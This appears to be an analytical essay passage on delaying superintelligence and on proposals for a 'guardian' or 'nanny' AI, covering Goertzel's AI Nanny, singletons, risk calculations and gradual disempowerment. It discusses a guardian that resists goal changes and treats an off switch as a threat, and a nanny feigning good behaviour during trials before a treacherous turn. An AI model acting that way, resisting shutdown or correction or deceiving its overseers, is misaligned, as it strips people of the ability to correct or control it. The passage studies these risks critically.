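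About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence that worked as hoped would prevent half of those deaths, a 20-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths that it could have prevented, equal to 7.5% of the people now alive. If only people now alive count, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. By this rough calculation, someone who puts that chance at 10% should support a 20-year ban only if it would remove more than three quarters of the risk. The required reduction is smaller if Tool AI would prevent many of these deaths anyway, or if future generations count.

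Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of a ban. Inspections could leak secrets, the United States would lose its technological lead, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They consider the alternative to a ban worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might hold unrivalled power. That is plausible, but a surveillance system built to enforce the ban could remain in place after the ban ended.

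### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act after Amodei's first essay. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. The labs had signed only the voluntary White House accord. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that by October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability. Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) that the fears were "becoming a panic".

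Strict liability rules resembling one part of Aguirre's plan take effect in Europe on 9 December 2026, but they make companies pay for harm rather than forbid them to build anything. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed it. Such a pact could lead to a ban or change very little, depending on what its signatories count as control.

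Some people want governments to prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether they need one. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* argues for steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. The staged version of the draft treaty likewise starts with transparency and trust-building measures. The United States has taken one such step with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

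## Permanent protection by a guardian AI

A ban on superintelligence becomes harder to enforce as better methods let more people build a dangerous system with less computing power. A guardian AI would replace human inspectors, and if it were more capable than anyone trying to build a rival, it could find dangerous projects early and stop them. People might want a guardian even after researchers had learned to align AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that making some AI systems safe is not enough, because someone must also prevent nearly all the others from doing considerable harm. If only a superhuman system can reliably stop another, people will need one to protect them for as long as anyone can build another.

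### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel worked out an early version of the idea. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, control a vast number of robots, and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and people's homes. Its designers would give it these goals and limits:

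- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing.
- It prevents the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to do its work.
- It strongly resists changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It avoids actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It listens to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.
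- Within 200 years it hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

The nanny's purpose is to delay the Singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence that would transform the world, until people know how to make it go well. Goertzel admits that 200 years is arbitrary, and would consider starting the nanny again if people had not solved the problem by then. Goertzel's later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

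Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do more damage, and that human regulators are falling behind. He dislikes his own proposal and compares it to government, which he also finds odious but necessary. When critics ask how the AI nanny would notice someone building a smarter machine, he tells them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a roomful of chimps.

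His case depends most on the premise that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. He imagines a machine whose designers write an explicit list of its goals. He concedes that building a nanny might be harder if its designers only weakly understood how it represented things, as with a close copy of a human brain. That exception now covers the leading AI models, which their developers train and can only partly interpret.

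Goertzel also doubts that the nanny would seek power for itself. He reads Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs would tend to seek power, a form of instrumental convergence, as mainly evolutionary, so that it applies only to an AI competing with equals. Sotala and Yampolskiy present it as an economic argument, by which even an AI without rivals would have a motive to protect its position. The nanny's instructions would strengthen that motive, because an off switch is a technology that threatens its ability to do its work.

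### One power at the top

While it ruled, the nanny would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a sufficiently powerful friendly superintelligence would all qualify. A singleton may contain many groups pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

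A singleton could solve problems that competing powers cannot solve separately. It could end arms races and change the conditions of competition so that selfish AI systems stopped spreading at the expense of others. Bostrom thinks it might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. A good singleton would then bring the yearly risk close to zero and keep it there, as permanent protection requires.

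A bad singleton could be just as stable. When a country adopts ruinous policies, people can leave, other countries can overtake or invade it, and its citizens can see that their neighbours live better. A singleton has no neighbours to provide these checks, so "all the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom writes. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce this danger, but a bad one would have little reason to.

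### Two futures from Michael Bess

The historian Michael Bess (2018) imagines ordinary life under this kind of protection in "Plan B for strong AI", a draft chapter of *Wisdom at the Brink*. He would prefer humanity to hold off building superintelligent machines until it can guarantee their safety, but doubts that it will wait. He tells two stories about what might follow if the machines turned out stable and obedient.

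In 2114, a single group controls the machines, and the narrator, who left a job at Boeing to paint, is delighted. Robots called Synthias have nearly ended poverty, everyone on Earth receives a comfortable income, and a shield in space is reversing global warming. The ruling Freedom Party has a monopoly on military force, and its Synthias have caught every group that tried to create an uncontrollable superintelligence, sometimes only just in time. Critics can hold rallies and complain on the radio, but the party does not allow real elections. The narrator would take a bullet for President Finwood, who seems to have been in power for about thirty years.

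The other story is set in 2119. All of humankind owns the Synthias, and the United Nations holds them in trust. The narrator, Bruce, investigates illegal AI projects for the UN. The Synthias give him leads by spotting suspicious hardware purchases, hidden payments and patterns in encrypted messages. Countries take turns on the Security Council, but the Synthias devise the laws and the economic and military policies. The delegates debate each proposal, agree that it makes sense and adopt it.

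Shared ownership is an improvement, because no faction can turn the machines on everybody else. It does much less to keep people in charge. The delegates of 2119 have the right to refuse the machines' advice, but they understand too little to know when they should. Both stories also assume that the guardian is obedient, and Bess says he has no idea how designers would achieve that. In *Planet in Peril*, his published book on the same dangers, Bess (2022) places his hopes in a reformed United Nations, and the book has no chapter called "Plan B".

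### Exchanging a yearly risk for a single one

Without a guardian, people face some risk every year that somebody's AI will take over. Building one replaces this with a single risk *q* that the guardian is itself misaligned. If an aligned guardian never fails later, people's chance of staying safe is 1 − *q*, however long the period. Without a guardian, the chance of lasting *t* years at a constant yearly risk *h* is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The two are equal when

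*t* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *h*)

With a yearly risk of 1% and a *q* of 30%, this is about 35 years, so the guardian is the safer choice only for people who care about a longer period than that. If *q* is 60%, the threshold rises to about 91 years.

| Yearly risk without a guardian | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% | *q* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 years | 356 years | 916 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 35 years | 91 years |
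| 3.5% | 3 years | 10 years | 26 years |

On these assumptions, any constant yearly risk eventually ends in failure, so even a guardian that would probably destroy humanity is the safer choice over a long enough period. This conclusion is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

An aligned guardian might still fail later. If its own yearly risk were 0.5%, the 35 years would become 71, and it too would eventually fail. The risk without a guardian might also fall over time. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, humanity would have an 82% chance of lasting forever, and a guardian with a *q* of 30% would never be worth building. *h* and *q* also can't be chosen separately, because a person who thinks the yearly risk is high because alignment is difficult should expect *q* to be high for the same reason.

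People could also build the guardian later. Waiting ten years at a yearly risk of 1% exposes them to about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Waiting is still safer if research in that time cuts *q* from 30% to below about 23%, and they can repeat the calculation after the ten years. This favours waiting when alignment research is going well, and building sooner when research has stalled and the outside danger is high.

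The timing of a catastrophe also matters. A misaligned guardian would probably take over near the start, while the yearly risk without a guardian is spread over decades, so people could live safely for years before a catastrophe. In the 30% example, someone who wanted the most years of safety on average, rather than the best chance of being safe at the end, would choose the guardian only for periods longer than about 76 years.

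*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of a similar choice, found that a one-time risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But he counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise die of something. He stresses in a note that he has not worked out which timing would minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, which is the risk a guardian is meant to minimise.

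### Alignment first, then whose values?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI, according to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. Goertzel has a partial answer. He thinks the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and the nanny would not redesign itself. But it would still need the right goals when it took control of the world's robots, and its builders could not have tested it in that position. Goertzel wants them to see how it behaves before giving it much power, but a nanny planning a treacherous turn would behave well during that trial.

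Somebody also has to decide what the guardian protects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so even an aligned system may threaten catastrophe. If so, *q* understates the danger, because it leaves out a guardian that faithfully serves the wrong people. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a text in which Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of global power by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst catastrophes.

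Goertzel proposes that an open, international and democratic community develop the nanny. He says its developers would have good reason not to give themselves a secret override, because anyone who suspected there was one might torture them for the password. That threat would do little to deter a government with an army. Goertzel accepts that installing a nanny would take either unusual cooperation between the great powers or one party acting without everybody else's permission. A country that expected a rival to act without permission might go to war to prevent it, and *q* does not include this risk either.

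Even well-meaning builders would lock in the values of their own time. A guardian built in 1826 with a 200-year mandate would stay in power until 2026 with values from a time when slavery was legal across most of the British Empire and women had no vote in any national election. Its rule against doing what a strong majority opposed would not have helped a minority whom the majority was content to oppress. Builders could instruct a guardian to update its values as people's views changed, but they would then have to specify which changes counted as progress and which as manipulation, possibly by the guardian itself.

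Because the nanny resists changing its goals, such errors are hard to correct. Goertzel suggests instructing it to be open-minded as a safeguard, but grants that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He also considers the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny takes over, when nobody could undo the mistake, but he offers no remedy.

### Safe, but no longer in charge

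Even if the guardian works and its builders chose its values well, people might still lose their influence over the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that loss could happen without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well at present partly because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Once AI can do the work, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case for some governments that live on oil revenue. Each company or ministry that hands decisions to AI may be acting sensibly, and the AI may do exactly what it was asked, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

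Their argument applies most directly to a guardian when it concerns policing. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and rulers who know this are more careful about the orders they give. An AI security force that could predict crime and unrest might keep people very safe, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it also "eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution". A guardian would be such a force for the whole planet. The more reliably it prevented a rival AI from emerging, the less people could do if they came to regret having the guardian.

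Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, limiting what AI systems may own, taxing their revenues, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them will fall behind those that don't, and they say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping people's gradual loss of influence to AI. A guardian could impose the limits on every country at once, so that no country would fall behind by adopting them. But people would then depend on a guardian they had little influence over to preserve their influence over everything else.

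Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this kind of scenario too deterministic. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe processes that reinforce one another but neglect those that counteract them. People who expect to lose their place in society may organise, change the law or fight, well before the technology is ready. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly under today's governments. It is less reassuring once a guardian is in place, because such resistance works only against a power that cannot anticipate it.

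A time limit on the guardian's rule is meant to prevent the loss from becoming permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends considering whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, which would be very difficult after two centuries. Amadori and colleagues record the worry that superintelligent systems could become so embedded in infrastructure that people would be reluctant or unable to shut them down. Even if the nanny had abolished involuntary death, so that some people still remembered running the world without it, they would not have done so for two centuries. In any case, Goertzel's nanny would not return control to people, because its mandate is to pass control to a more intelligent AI, which would become a second guardian.

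### Narrow duties and several guardians

The best answer to the problem of lock-in is to give the guardian only one job. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes such a guardian, the Gatekeeper from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another. Bostrom likewise suggests that a machine singleton could be a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" whose presence people would hardly notice in daily life. A gatekeeper would not need a theory of the good life, so its builders would have far fewer values to get right, and people could go on arguing about the rest.

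A narrow duty can still require very broad powers. As dangerous AI became cheaper to build, the gatekeeper would have to watch more and more computers, eventually including those in people's homes. It would also have to decide what counts as a superintelligence, and an overly cautious definition would forbid much useful research. Conn notes that technological progress would be "forever stymied". Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are abundant in Tegmark's scenario, and a gatekeeper would allow them. It could therefore do its job perfectly while people lost their economic and political influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

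The other reply is to have several guardians that check one another. Hinton, for example, hopes that most motherly AIs would restrain the few that stopped caring. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that defensive AI systems will be at least as smart as any attacker, so advanced AIs will keep one another from dominating humanity. Whether this helps depends on how likely each guardian is to be misaligned. Suppose there are three, any two can overpower the third, and each independently has a 30% chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least two are misaligned is about 22%, which is lower than the 30% risk with one guardian. If each has a 60% chance of being misaligned, that chance rises to about 65%, which is higher than the risk with one guardian.

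If one loyal guardian could hold off two disloyal ones, the risk in the first case would fall to about 3%. That would require defence to be much easier than attack, which equal intelligence does not guarantee, since an attacker can choose one weak point while the defender has to cover them all. The guardians' faults would probably not be independent either. If one company trained all three by the same flawed method, they could all be misaligned, and the risk would still be 30%. Using different developers and methods would reduce that danger, but the guardians would then be more likely to disagree about what they were guarding, and they could fight each other or divide the world between them.
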